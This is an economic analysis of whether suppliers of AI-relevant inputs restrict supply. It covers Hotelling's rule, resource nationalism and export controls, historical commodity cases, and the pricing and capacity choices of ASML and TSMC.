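The comparison is weaker on scarcity. IAPS cites demand that far exceeds supply and a flagship Nvidia processor that costs three times as much as one did five years ago, after inflation. This is evidence of a shortage, which ends if suppliers build enough. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call chips and fabs likely bottlenecks in the short term but "clearly reproducible", unlike the minerals that go into them. The price comparison is also between an old product and a much better one, whereas a barrel of oil holds about as much energy as it did five years ago. If each generation of processor does five times the work of the last, two generations do 25 times as much, and at three times the price each unit of work costs 88 per cent less.

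Oil and chips also differ in what happens after the sale. Buyers burn oil, so they need a constant flow of it, and a country under embargo has only its stockpile and whatever it can produce itself. IAPS gives the example of the US embargo on Japan in 1941. Accelerators go on working for years, and what matters to AI developers is the installed stock:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − share retired) + new chips

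Suppose developers' stock of chips is 100, a fifth of it goes out of use each year, and fabs add 80. After a year the stock is 160. If suppliers cut new chips by a quarter, to 60, it is 140, so developers have 12.5 per cent less compute than without the cut but still 40 per cent more than before. Repeated cuts would widen the shortfall, and cuts hurt developers with small stocks more.

Whoever controls the flow of new chips can therefore slow the growth of compute without reducing what already exists. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes this point about a possible government reserve that would buy new AI chips and release them gradually. The reserve would slow AI progress but not reverse it, because existing compute would stay in use. The stored chips would lose value quickly, so Sastry and colleagues suggest recovering some of the cost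 by letting others use them in the meantime for work such as graphics rendering.

### Delaying new capacity

A chip maker can't save its output, but it can delay building a plant, much as an oil owner can leave oil in the ground. A year's delay loses the chip maker a year of production, while the oil owner still has every barrel to sell.

Because of that loss, an expected boom has opposite effects on chipmakers and oil owners. The $20 billion fab from the previous section has earnings worth $32 billion if the boom lasts. If the company is certain that it will, building at once brings a gain of $12 billion. Building a year later means missing $3 billion of earnings, which leaves a gain of $9 billion, worth about $8.2 billion today, so the company builds now. In the two-period example, the same certainty led oil owners to keep back 95 per cent of their stock.

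A chip maker that believes in the boom but still delays building must have another reason. It may be protecting the price of the chips it already sells, which an incumbent with a large market share has reason to do. Building quickly may also be too expensive. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the cost of adding compute rises disproportionately with the speed of expansion, because specialised equipment and materials are hard to scale up. In the example, waiting a year would be worthwhile if it cut the cost of the fab by more than $4.2 billion.

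If TSMC or a memory maker builds new capacity slowly, Hotelling's rule is not the explanation. The company either doubts that the boom will last, finds building faster too expensive, or wants to keep prices up. It is restricting supply only in the last case.

### Resources in a fast-growing economy

The rule could matter more for inputs that do come out of the ground. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek argues that if AI eventually does most work, compute and robots may become cheap relative to land, energy and raw materials, since machines can make more machines but not more land. How far rents would rise depends on spending. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models an economy in which rents on fixed resources go up if cheaper manufactured goods leave people with more money to bid for those resources.

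Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, are more cautious about timing. Natural resources now earn about 5 per cent of the world's income, and they see few signs that this share is rising. They expect it to approach 100 per cent only when solar panels and robot factories have more or less filled the world.

These economists all treat resources as a fixed supply or a share of income, not as something owners choose when to sell. Applying Hotelling's rule to AI-driven growth is therefore an inference from their work, and whether owners would hold back supply depends on interest rates as well as prices. Owners who foresee a boom while interest rates are still low would hold back, for the reason given in the two-period example.

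When growth is fast, interest rates are probably high too, so delaying a sale means giving up more interest. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, machines can do all human work after 20 years, and the economy then grows by 18 per cent a year. With the values they chose, capital earns 40 per cent a year after depreciation. In their version of the model with minerals, the return on a fixed mineral supply rises in step with output. Even if growth stayed at 18 per cent with minerals scarce, that return would rise much more slowly than money earning interest. Slower growth wouldn't change this, because with these values the interest rate is always 4 percentage points plus twice the growth rate of consumption.

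Owners in such an economy would want to sell sooner. In the two-period example with the boom, raising the interest rate from 10 to 100 per cent increases first-period sales from 4.8 to 33.3. Owners of gas or copper would therefore have the most reason to hold back supply in the years before an AI boom, if they expected the boom and lenders did not.

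## When do governments restrict the resources they control?

In most countries the minerals in the ground belong to the state, and governments want jobs, factories and influence abroad as well as profit. Resource nationalism is a state's use of control over a resource in its territory to gain revenue, industry or political leverage. Scholars disagree on how to define it, with economists tending to describe it as a risk to foreign companies and development scholars as a way for producing countries to keep more of what their resources earn (Ostrowski, 2023, *The twilight of resource nationalism*).

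### The tools

A royalty gives the government a share of the value of each tonne, while state ownership gives it all the profit and all the costs. Either can change who gets the money without changing how much of the resource reaches the world market.

Governments can also restrict exports. An export tax makes a metal cheaper at home than abroad, which helps domestic factories that use it. A quota caps the tonnage exported, and permit holders gain from the resulting price gap. A ban on raw exports means mines can sell only to domestic smelters. Licences let officials decide case by case, so they can single out one country. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid export quotas and bans but allow export taxes.

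These border measures let a state create market power that its companies lack. If a hundred mines compete, none of them holds back, but an export tax cuts the foreign sales of all of them at once. The most profitable tax, as a share of the world price, is 1/ε, the same as a monopolist's markup. Here ε is the elasticity of foreign demand for that one country's exports. If the country uses little of the metal itself, then

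ε = (d + (1 − s) × r) / s

where s is its share of world supply, d is the elasticity of world demand, and r is the percentage by which other producers raise output when the price rises by 1 per cent. If d and r are both 0.5, a country with 20 per cent of supply faces an elasticity of 4.5, and its best tax is 22 per cent of the price. With 70 per cent of supply the elasticity is 0.93, so the country gains by cutting further. But r grows as other countries open mines. If it reaches 3, the elasticity facing the large producer is 2, and a tax that once looked too low may be too high.

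The OECD (2026) finds that export restrictions on critical raw materials have increased fivefold since 2009, although their number grew by only 0.6 per cent in 2024. Taxes and licences are still the most common restrictions, but nearly a quarter of the new measures in 2024 were outright bans.

### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971, Raymond Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain", in which power shifts from a foreign company to its host government. Before a mine exists, the company can take its money elsewhere, so a government that wants the investment offers generous terms. The company carries most of the initial cost, and once it has spent the money, it cannot move the mine. By then the government can see that the project works and the original terms start to look too generous, so it demands new ones.

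Suppose a mine costs $1 billion to build and then earns $200 million a year above its running costs for ten years. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the company needs about $163 million a year to recover its investment, so before construction the government can ask for at most $37 million a year. After construction, the company does better to stay than to leave as long as it keeps any of the $200 million, so the government can ask for almost all of it. If the metal's price rises and the mine earns $400 million a year, the government has even more to gain by breaking its agreement with the company. But it risks losing investment in future mines, because other investors will have seen what happened.

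Oil nationalisations seem to fit this account. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) found that between 1960 and 2006, governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. Ostrowski describes a lull from 1986 to 2005, when prices were low. But Ostrowski also cites Kennedy and Tiede, who studied the same years and found little evidence that high prices cause nationalisation. They argued that a government that only wants revenue can renegotiate its share, so one that takes over the whole company probably wants control.

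Ostrowski attributes the nationalisations of the 1960s and 1970s to decolonisation. The timing gives this some support, since the wave began in the 1950s, as Bauerle Danzman notes in a *Book Review Roundtable*, well before the price jump of 1973. Producing states also helped to cause that jump, so some of the link between prices and nationalisation may run the other way. High prices probably make seizure more attractive, but two oil booms, one of which had barely begun when the data end, are limited evidence. Governments can also limit sales when prices are low, as Congo did with cobalt after the price had collapsed.

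### Dependence as leverage

A government may also restrict a resource to change another country's behaviour. Albert Hirschman set out the theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain influence over its neighbours. Both countries gain from trade, but one may lose far more if the trade stops, which gives the other power over it. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) point out in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which comes from Hirschman's book, originally measured the power of nations, although economists now use it for firms.

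Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, extended the idea from pairs of countries to networks. Businesses seeking efficiency route much of the world's finance and communication through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network. By that test, ASML's lithography machines give a state a great deal of this kind of leverage, while copper ore gives it little.

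Clayton and his co-authors turned the argument into a formal model in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026). In it, a powerful state makes a demand and threatens to withhold its inputs. The target complies if

value with access − cost of the demand ≥ value without access

The state can therefore demand at most the gap between the two values. It can widen the gap by threatening to withhold several inputs at once, such as loans and machinery.

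The gap grows very quickly as the state approaches full control of an input. Losing a supplier multiplies the input's effective cost by 1/√(1 − share) in the type of demand function the three economists use to measure power, if the elasticity of substitution between suppliers is 3.

| Supplier's share of the input | Effective cost after a cut-off |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times as high |
| 85% | 2.6 times as high |
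| 95% | 4.5 times as high |
| 99% | 10 times as high |

A buyer that cuts its dependence from 95 to 85 per cent removes more than half of the extra cost. The calculation assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand at their old prices, so it understates the damage in the first months.

A state can gain more by threatening to cut off supply than by doing so. Suppose it earns $4 billion a year from selling an input, and its customer would lose $50 billion a year without that input. While the threat stands, the state keeps its $4 billion and might extract a concession worth many times that. If it stops selling, it loses the $4 billion and gets no concession unless the customer gives in. The customer's loss also shrinks as it finds other sources. But the threat works only if the customer believes it, and customers may stop believing a state that never cuts anyone off.

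Customers who believe a threat to restrict supply start to diversify. Russia once supplied about 40 per cent of the European Union's gas imports. *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power* (Wood, 2026) describes Europe's rapid and costly search for alternatives when Russia cut deliveries after invading Ukraine. After 2014, Russia also reduced its exposure to Western financial sanctions by building its own payment system. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's battery industry, observes that a state that controls an input has reason to obstruct efforts to diversify.

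A government may do better by promising restraint in how it uses the resources it controls. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton et al., 2026) shows that a dominant state can gain by committing itself to limited demands, for instance through international rules, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. The promise has to be binding, or buyers will expect the state to break it once they depend on its supplies.

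All this makes the historical record hard to interpret. Successful threats often go unrecorded because the target complies before any restriction is imposed, so failures are overrepresented among the known cases. Governments wanted different things in the four cases below, only two of which began with a political dispute.

### Oil, 1973

In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States and the Netherlands to weaken support for Israel. World supply fell by about 7 per cent, and the price of a barrel rose from about $3 to almost $12 by January. Companies rerouted tankers, so the embargo did not isolate the two target countries. The damage came from the cut in total output, which hurt every importer.

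The producers ended the embargo on the United States in March 1974. Several European governments and Japan had moved closer to the Arab position, but the United States went on supporting Israel. The producers made much more money because the price stayed high. Importers responded by building strategic reserves, burning less oil in power stations and drilling in the North Sea and Alaska. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) saw its share of world output fall from about half in 1973 to less than 30 per cent by 1985.

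OPEC introduced quotas in 1982 to defend the oil price, but its members largely ignored them. The political scientist Jeff Colgan calculated that they produced more than their quotas allowed 96 per cent of the time between 1982 and 2009. Saudi Arabia compensated at first, cutting its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to about 3.5 million in 1985. It then stopped doing so, and the price fell by about half in 1986. Cartel members are tempted to cheat, as Cournot identified, and the temptation is stronger in oil because governments can raise output quickly and conceal some of their exports.

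### Rare earths, 2010

China cut its export quota for rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, by about 40 per cent for 2010. A territorial dispute with Japan that September led to further restrictions. China said the quotas protected the environment and a finite resource, but they also gave manufacturers a reason to move to China, where the metals stayed cheap. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) reports that world prices rose 10- to 45-fold and stayed high for about five years. China relaxed the controls in 2015 after losing a WTO case.

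Japan's government helped to finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and Japanese companies redesigned their products to need less rare-earth material. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports fell from about 90 per cent to about 60. By the formula above, that cuts the extra cost of losing Chinese supply from 216 per cent to 58 per cent. Japan is more vulnerable than this average suggests, because it still depends almost entirely on China for the heavy rare earths used in the most heat-resistant magnets.

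Alfaro and colleagues searched patents worldwide and found a surge outside China in techniques for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. Exports grew faster in the industries most exposed to the shortage. Industries one standard deviation more sensitive to rare earths than average increased their exports 0.35 percentage points a year faster in 2010–18, relative to 2002–09. China's own rare-earth industries saw no similar gain. In the economists' model, China gains a lot if technology stays fixed but only modestly once foreign firms adapt.

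That is evidence that the policy failed to draw industry to China. It is weaker evidence that China lost its leverage, since the country still does about 90 per cent of rare earth processing. Companies can usually cut their use of an input faster than a new industry can be built to supply it, and once prices fell, new refineries elsewhere struggled to compete. China imposed new controls on rare earths in 2025.

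### Nickel, 2014 and 2020

Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2014 to attract smelters. It relaxed the ban in 2017 and restored it in January 2020. Chinese stainless-steel and battery companies, which depended on the ore, moved their processing to Indonesia. Indonesia's share of the world's mined nickel grew from about a sixth in 2017 to about 60 per cent in 2024. Its exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022, partly because of an unusually high nickel price.

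Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports reduced the supply of ore abroad but greatly increased the supply of metal. Nickel averaged more than $25,000 a tonne in 2022 and less than $17,000 in 2024, and mines in Australia closed. The European Union won a WTO ruling against the ban in 2022, but the case is unresolved because Indonesia appealed to a tribunal that has no judges.

Indonesia got the refining industry it wanted, but it is less clear how much the country gained, because Chinese companies control roughly three quarters of the refining capacity and the government granted long tax holidays. Alfaro and colleagues also cite work by Kee and Xie that found unintended harm to Indonesia's own downstream industries. Few countries could copy the policy, because it relied on Indonesia's very large share of the ore and on buyers with the money and skill to build smelters there quickly.

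### Cobalt, 2025

The Democratic Republic of the Congo, which mines about three quarters of the world's cobalt, restricted exports because it wanted a higher price. It suspended them in February 2025, when cobalt was near $21,000 a tonne after years of oversupply. In October it replaced the suspension with quotas. The quotas for 2026 and 2027 are 96,600 tonnes a year, less than half of the roughly 220,000 tonnes the country produced in 2024. By the end of 2025 the price was above $50,000 a tonne.

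At those prices, 96,600 tonnes would bring in about $4.8 billion. The whole 2024 output, more than twice as much metal, would bring in $4.6 billion at the old price. Congo also gives up little by waiting, because most of its cobalt is a by-product of copper. The mines can keep selling copper and store the cobalt for later.

Buyers already use alternatives to Congolese cobalt. Battery makers can switch to cobalt-free lithium iron phosphate, and Indonesia's nickel plants produce cobalt as a by-product outside Congo's quota. *Rough trade*, an Emerging Europe article on the spread of such restrictions, argues that they raise revenue only briefly. Whether that is true for Congo depends on how many battery makers switch before the government lets exports rise again.

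### Mines and fabs

Vernon's bargain assumes that the asset keeps working after the investor leaves. A mine often does, if the state can hire engineers and sell the ore. A leading-edge fab needs spare parts and servicing for its foreign machines, imported chemicals, experienced engineers, and chip designers willing to send it their work. If the $1 billion mine above runs for ten years after a seizure, its earnings are worth about $1.2 billion to the state. If a fab with the same annual earnings could run for only one year before parts ran out or staff left, its earnings would be worth about $180 million.

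The bargain also doesn't obsolesce in the same way, because a fab needs heavy new investment for each generation of chips. If the host government demands too much, the company can build the next fab in another country.

Banning exports would bring in even less revenue. Taiwan and South Korea sell most of their advanced chips abroad. If sales stopped, their customers would lose far more than they would, which gives the two countries great power in Hirschman's sense. But a ban would immediately hurt their own economies, and the countries that supply their chipmaking tools could retaliate. A threat to stop exports would therefore be hard to believe except in an extreme crisis.

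A gallium refinery is much more like a mine. China can run one with its own equipment and workers, and it would lose very little revenue by restricting exports. Even at $500 a kilogram, the world's 2025 output of primary gallium would have sold for about $450 million. Akimitsu notes that states in this position use their power more through export licences than through prices, which fits an input that earns them so little.

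The obsolescing bargain may fit data centres better than fabs. A company that builds a data centre cannot move the building or its grid connection, so the host government can later raise the company's taxes or electricity charges. The company can remove the accelerators, though, and they are usually the most expensive part.

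## How does ASML use its monopoly on EUV machines?

As the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, ASML meets most of the conditions under which a company gains by selling less. Yet for years it raised prices only about as fast as the machines improved, and it earned a lower margin than its largest customer. In 2026 it began to ask for larger price increases. It is also expanding production, though too slowly to fill all its customers' orders.

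### Why there is only one maker

An EUV machine makes its light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser, three times each. The last hit makes the droplet so hot that it gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs that light, so the machine steers it with mirrors instead of lenses. Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, interviewed in March 2026 for *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, says each machine has about 18 mirrors. Each mirror is coated with many very thin layers, and a small defect in one can ruin the chips. The wafer and the stencil that carries the circuit pattern move in opposite directions and have to stay aligned to within about a nanometre.

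ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing EUV lithography. Nikon and Canon, its Japanese competitors in older kinds of lithography, gave up on EUV during that time. A newcomer would also need suppliers. Carl Zeiss SMT in Germany is the only company that makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the laser. ASML bought Cymer, the Californian maker of the light source, in 2013 and owns 24.9 per cent of Zeiss SMT.

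ASML is a monopolist that buys its mirrors from another monopolist, Zeiss SMT. ASML's stake in Zeiss SMT reduces the problem of double markups, because about a quarter of any extra profit Zeiss SMT makes on mirrors belongs to ASML.

### Prices and margins

Patel puts the price of an EUV machine at $300 million to $400 million. Yang reports in Wallstreetcn (2026) that ASML's newest type, High NA, prints finer patterns in a single pass and costs more than €350 million. Most of the machines in use are the older Low-NA type. ASML expects to ship about 65 EUV machines in 2026, according to its *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and chief executive Christophe Fouquet called this an increase of more than 50 per cent. Finviz reports that the company had a backlog of about $46.5 billion at the end of 2025, compared with sales of $39.2 billion that year.

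ASML has a purer monopoly than TSMC, Nvidia or SK Hynix, but lower margins. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of production, was 52.8 per cent in 2025, compared with about 60 per cent for TSMC and, in the year to January 2026, about 71 per cent for Nvidia. Its operating margin, which also subtracts research and overheads, was about 35 per cent in 2025, compared with about 49 per cent for SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory. ASML's figures include service and older machines, which face some competition, so its margin on EUV alone may be higher.

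The low margin is surprising because EUV machines make up so little of the cost of AI computing. Patel estimates that about $1.2 billion worth of machines can print, in a year, the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre costing about $50 billion. If the machines last ten years, they print the chips for ten such data centres, so they account for roughly 0.25 per cent of the total cost. Doubling their price would hardly affect how many data centres companies build.

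ASML uses what it calls value-based pricing. It estimates how much more a new machine is worth to a chipmaker than the previous one, and charges for part of the difference. The research firm Bernstein found that the average price of an EUV machine has risen by the same percentage as the number of wafers it can process per hour. If a machine that handles 230 wafers an hour costs $350 million, a successor that handles 260 would cost about $396 million. The chipmaker would pay the same per wafer for the machine, but would need fewer machines, less floor space and fewer staff.

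In early 2026, when asked whether they would use the shortage to charge more, ASML's managers said their pricing was "not based on the squeeze" that customers were in (MBI Deep Dives, *ASML 2Q'26*). By July, Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, was telling analysts that ASML had "better pricing power" and was discussing higher prices with customers. *ASML's rumored move to raise lithography prices sets up rare clash* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the plan to raise prices as rare for ASML, and TSMC reportedly objected.

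ASML finished those talks with its key customers by October. Dassen expects the new prices to have some effect in 2027 and their full effect from 2028, because customers order far ahead. *ASML podnosi ceny części do maszyn litograficznych o 10%* (Wedelek, 2026) relays a Korean press report that prices for both EUV and older machines will rise by 10 per cent in January 2027, and that Samsung and SK Hynix have accepted. ASML's margin reached 57.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, before the new prices took effect. Dassen attributed the increase in margin mainly to upgrades for machines that customers already own.

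### Why it did not charge more

Five companies (TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel) buy nearly all the EUV machines, and each can postpone buying a new model. TSMC judged the new High NA model too expensive for mass production and used it only for research. TSMC now plans to introduce it into production around 2030, while Intel already runs wafers on it and Samsung plans to start in 2028. TSMC could wait because a chipmaker can print a fine pattern by exposing the wafer twice on an older machine.

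The strongest competition for ASML's EUV machines therefore often comes from its own older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. ASML's calculations, reproduced by Bernstein, show that one EUV exposure became cheaper than two DUV exposures for conventional DRAM only in 2024. A much higher EUV price before then would have given memory makers a good reason to stay with DUV. But two exposures take twice the machine time, which chipmakers don't have when their fabs are full. This is consistent with ASML's timing, since it began to push for higher prices just as DUV became a less useful alternative. The number of buyers is also growing slightly. Reuters reports, in an article carried by Euronext, that ASML's plans now allow for Terafab, a chip plant that Elon Musk is building in Texas.

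In 2012 three of ASML's customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, paid about €3.9 billion for 23 per cent of its shares and promised another €1.4 billion for research, much of it on EUV. While they held the shares, they got back some of what they paid for machines through their part of ASML's profit. But TSMC sold its stake in 2015 and Samsung sold the last of its shares in 2023, so customer ownership cannot explain why prices were still moderate in 2025.

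The investment is better evidence of how much ASML and its customers need each other. A new kind of lithography takes ten years or more to develop, and it is worthless unless chipmakers design their processes around it. ASML and TSMC now lead a consortium, joined by the other big chipmakers, to introduce larger stencils that will not be ready until the 2030s. A supplier that exploited every shortage would find it harder to get such commitments. Outsiders cannot measure how much this matters to ASML, but ASML still needs these commitments, whereas the old shareholdings no longer apply.

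Service income gives ASML another reason to keep machine prices down, but only while it has machines to spare. Every machine it sells brings in years of payments for maintenance, parts and upgrades, which came to €3.3 billion of its €11.7 billion in sales in the third quarter of 2026. ASML may therefore accept a lower price if that gets more machines into use. It can now sell every EUV machine it makes, so a lower price no longer brings in extra service income.

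Supplier limits help to explain how many EUV machines ASML sells, but they cannot explain why its prices are moderate. If Zeiss can make mirrors for only 65 machines, ASML could raise its price and still sell all 65.

### Is ASML holding back supply?

ASML plans to build about 30 per cent more Low-NA machines in 2027 than in 2026, and in July it was studying a further 30 per cent increase for 2028 (ASML, 2026). That would take it from 65 machines in 2026 to about 85 in 2027 and 110 in 2028. It has published no figures for 2029 or 2030. In October Fouquet said that even these increases would not meet demand and that the company was looking for ways to add more, especially from 2028.

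ASML sells upgrades that let chipmakers process more wafers on the machines they already have, and it is developing more. A company that wanted to keep machines scarce would probably not sell so many. ASML also gained little from scarcity in 2026. Ten more machines at $350 million each would have brought in $3.5 billion, or about $2 billion in gross profit at the company's average margin. To make up for that profit, ASML would have had to charge about $30 million more, or about 9 per cent, for each of the other 65 machines. It had already agreed prices for 2026, so the shortage reduced its sales without raising the price. Scarcity could be more profitable after 2028, when the new prices apply.

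Some evidence suggests that ASML could expand faster. It bought back about €1.1 billion of its own shares in the second quarter of 2026, so a lack of money is not limiting its expansion. Hsiao (2026), in *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, notes that the planned increases need no new cleanrooms. A company that wanted to expand faster might have started building them. But new cleanrooms would be of little use without more mirrors, light sources and engineers. On its July investor call, ASML said that any further increase would depend on coordination with its suppliers. According to Patel, Zeiss and Cymer have not tried to expand very much because few people in the supply chain believe AI companies' forecasts.

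Their caution is easier to understand given how long the machines last. If chipmakers own 300 EUV machines and want to print 20 per cent more wafers the next year, they need 60 new ones, which brings the total to 360. If they want only 10 per cent more the year after, they need 36, and ASML's sales of new machines fall by 40 per cent even though the chip industry is still growing. Zeiss would face the same fall, and its EUV mirror factories have no customer other than ASML.

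ASML also seems to have been surprised by demand. Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q3 2025 Investor Call earnings summary* (2026) lists ASML's 2030 targets as sales of €44 billion to €60 billion and a gross margin of 56 to 60 per cent. ASML now expects to reach the bottom of both ranges in 2026. A company that underestimated its market by four years would have too little capacity even if it did not want to restrict supply. The evidence so far suggests that caution and slow suppliers explain the limited supply, with little sign of deliberate restriction.

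### Will EUV machines limit AI chips?

Patel argues that EUV machines will become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029. He starts from the wafers needed to fill a one-gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's Rubin accelerators:

- 55,000 wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, each needing about 20 EUV exposures, or 1.1 million in total
- 6,000 wafers on its 5-nanometre process and 170,000 wafers of memory, which need about 0.9 million exposures between them

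A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time makes about 590,000 exposures a year. Two million exposures take 3.4 machines, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. He expects ASML to build about 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, which would raise the number in use from 250–300 to about 700. If all of them were used for AI chips, they could make enough for 200 gigawatts a year.

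That limit is high. Patel estimates that the United States is adding about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI wants 52 gigawatts a year for his company alone by 2030. The limit would constrain AI companies if several of them wanted capacity on that scale, or if chipmakers kept using a large share of the machines to make chips for phones, computers and other products.

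Patel expected ASML to build a little over 100 machines a year by 2030, but ASML now hopes to build 110 in 2028. The machines are also getting faster, which Patel left out for simplicity. ASML will introduce one rated at 260 wafers an hour in 2027, up from 230 today, and Finviz reports a goal of about 330 by the end of the decade. The table applies Patel's ratio to ASML's plan, starting from 275 machines.

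| ASML's output after 2028 | Machines in use, end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year | If each machine does 25% more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's forecast | 700 | 200 | 250 |
| Stays at 110 a year | 755 | 216 | 270 |
| Grows 30% a year | 864 | 247 | 309 |

The speed of the machines matters more here than the number ASML builds, and it is also the least certain part of the estimate. Patel's 75 wafers an hour is a third of the rated speed, partly because fine patterns need more light than the rating assumes and so take longer to expose. If the true average were 110, a gigawatt would need 2.3 machines instead of 3.5. A brighter light source shortens each exposure, and in April 2025 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, about twice the power Patel gives for current machines.

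Patel's interviewer raised a different objection, that the industry has found a way round every hard limit previously predicted for AI computing. Chipmakers could go back to 7-nanometre chips, which they can print with DUV machines alone. Patel agreed that this might happen if computing became valuable enough, but such chips would cost more to run and lose more performance than a comparison of raw speed suggests. EUV machines would then limit the supply of the best chips, while total supply could keep growing at a higher cost.

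### Possible rivals

Dutch and American export rules bar ASML from selling EUV machines to China, so the Chinese government has a reason to develop its own regardless of ASML's prices. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype in Shenzhen that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Patel also expects that China may have some EUV capacity by the end of the decade. Even with a working prototype, China would be far from matching the 65 reliable machines that ASML ships in a year, and optics as precise as Zeiss's are among the hardest parts to copy.

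In the United States, the start-up xLight is developing a light source driven by a particle accelerator, with up to $150 million of government support. The light source would replace one part of ASML's machine, so it could help ASML's customers print more wafers but wouldn't give them another supplier of the machines. Substrate, which has raised about $100 million, wants to replace EUV with X-rays. In an October 2025 interview with the analyst Ben Thompson, its chief executive, James Proud, presented the company as a challenger to TSMC.

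None of this gives ASML much reason to keep its prices low. The Chinese project would go ahead whatever ASML charges, and the start-ups would need years to match EUV in a working fab. Substrate also intends to make chips itself instead of selling machines, so TSMC and Samsung couldn't buy its machines even if its method works.

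## How does TSMC set prices and capacity?

TSMC makes the processors for nearly all leading AI accelerators and does most of the packaging that joins them to their memory. It raises prices by a few per cent a year. When planning capacity, it makes its own judgment of how far to trust customers' forecasts. Throughout 2026, demand for its leading-edge chips exceeded what it could make, and in October it told investors that supply would be even tighter in 2027.

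### Results in 2026

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, $ billion | 35.9 | 40.2 | 46.7 | 52.3–54.3 |
| Gross margin | 66.2% | 67.7% | 66.4% | 65–67% |
| Operating margin | 58.1% | 60.3% | 58.7% | 56.5–58.5% |
| Capital spending, $ billion | 11.1 | 15.7 | 13.8 | 19.4–23.4 |

The last figure in the table is what TSMC would have to spend to meet its budget for the year, not a figure the company has published. TSMC set the budget at $52 billion to $56 billion in January, raised it to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July, and kept it there in October. The July range was well above the $53.6 billion that analysts had expected, according to S&P Global (2026). C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, gave growing demand as the main reason for the increase, but said that tools had also become more expensive, so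 part of the extra money buys no extra capacity.

On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei described the gap between demand and supply as "very big". Zheng reports in Yicai (2026) that by October Wei could not say whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. The packaging shortage had eased in 2025 but returned, and Wei said in July that it was limiting customers' growth.

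### Small price rises

According to Taiwanese press reports, TSMC told customers in September 2025 to expect four years of price rises on its 2- to 5-nanometre processes (TrendForce, 2025). Nikkei reported a steeper round of increases for 2027 (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25 percent*).

| Takes effect | Processes | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 nanometres and below | 3–5% on average; another report has 3–10% |
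| Start of 2027 | Advanced | 5–10%, and up to 25% in some cases |
| Start of 2027 | Older | Up to 10% |

Prices rise more when customers move to a new generation. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives rumoured prices of $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer and $45,000 for a wafer on A16, the process that follows it.

If TSMC raised all its prices by 7.5 per cent and its costs stayed the same, its gross margin would rise from 66 to about 68 per cent. Its new fabs abroad, which cost more to run, will reduce the margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years. The planned increases may therefore do little more than maintain the margin.

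TSMC could almost certainly charge AI customers far more. Patel estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costing $50 billion needs about 55,000 wafers made on the 3-nanometre process. Even at the rumoured 2-nanometre price, those wafers would cost $1.65 billion, or 3.3 per cent of the total. Doubling that price would add about 3 per cent to the cost of the data centre if chip designers passed on only the extra cost.

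Wei says TSMC avoids sudden four- or fivefold price increases because its customers are partners who have to succeed in their own markets and could not survive them. This is plausible for phone makers, which bring in about a fifth of TSMC's revenue and are already paying more for memory, but less plausible for AI companies. TSMC has also begun to charge the two groups differently. TrendForce (2026) cites a report that high-performance chips will carry a premium on top of the 2027 increase, which would let TSMC collect more from AI customers without losing the phone makers.

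Wei also told analysts that he was jealous of the memory makers, one of which had reached a gross margin of 86 per cent. TSMC would have to charge about 2.4 times as much to match that. It may be holding back because it fears that designers would take their next products to other foundries. But *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain took the October call as a sign that TSMC is asserting its bargaining power more openly.

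### Who pays for caution?

In *TSMC Risk* (Stratechery, January 2026), the analyst Ben Thompson argues that TSMC's caution about building fabs may hurt its customers more than its prices do. TSMC's capital spending jumped in 2021 and then stayed roughly flat, falling slightly in both 2023 and 2024, although the large cloud companies started spending heavily on data centres soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A fab takes two to three years to build, so customers now lack the capacity of the fabs that TSMC did not start in 2023. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all told investors in late 2025 that they could use more computing capacity than they had.

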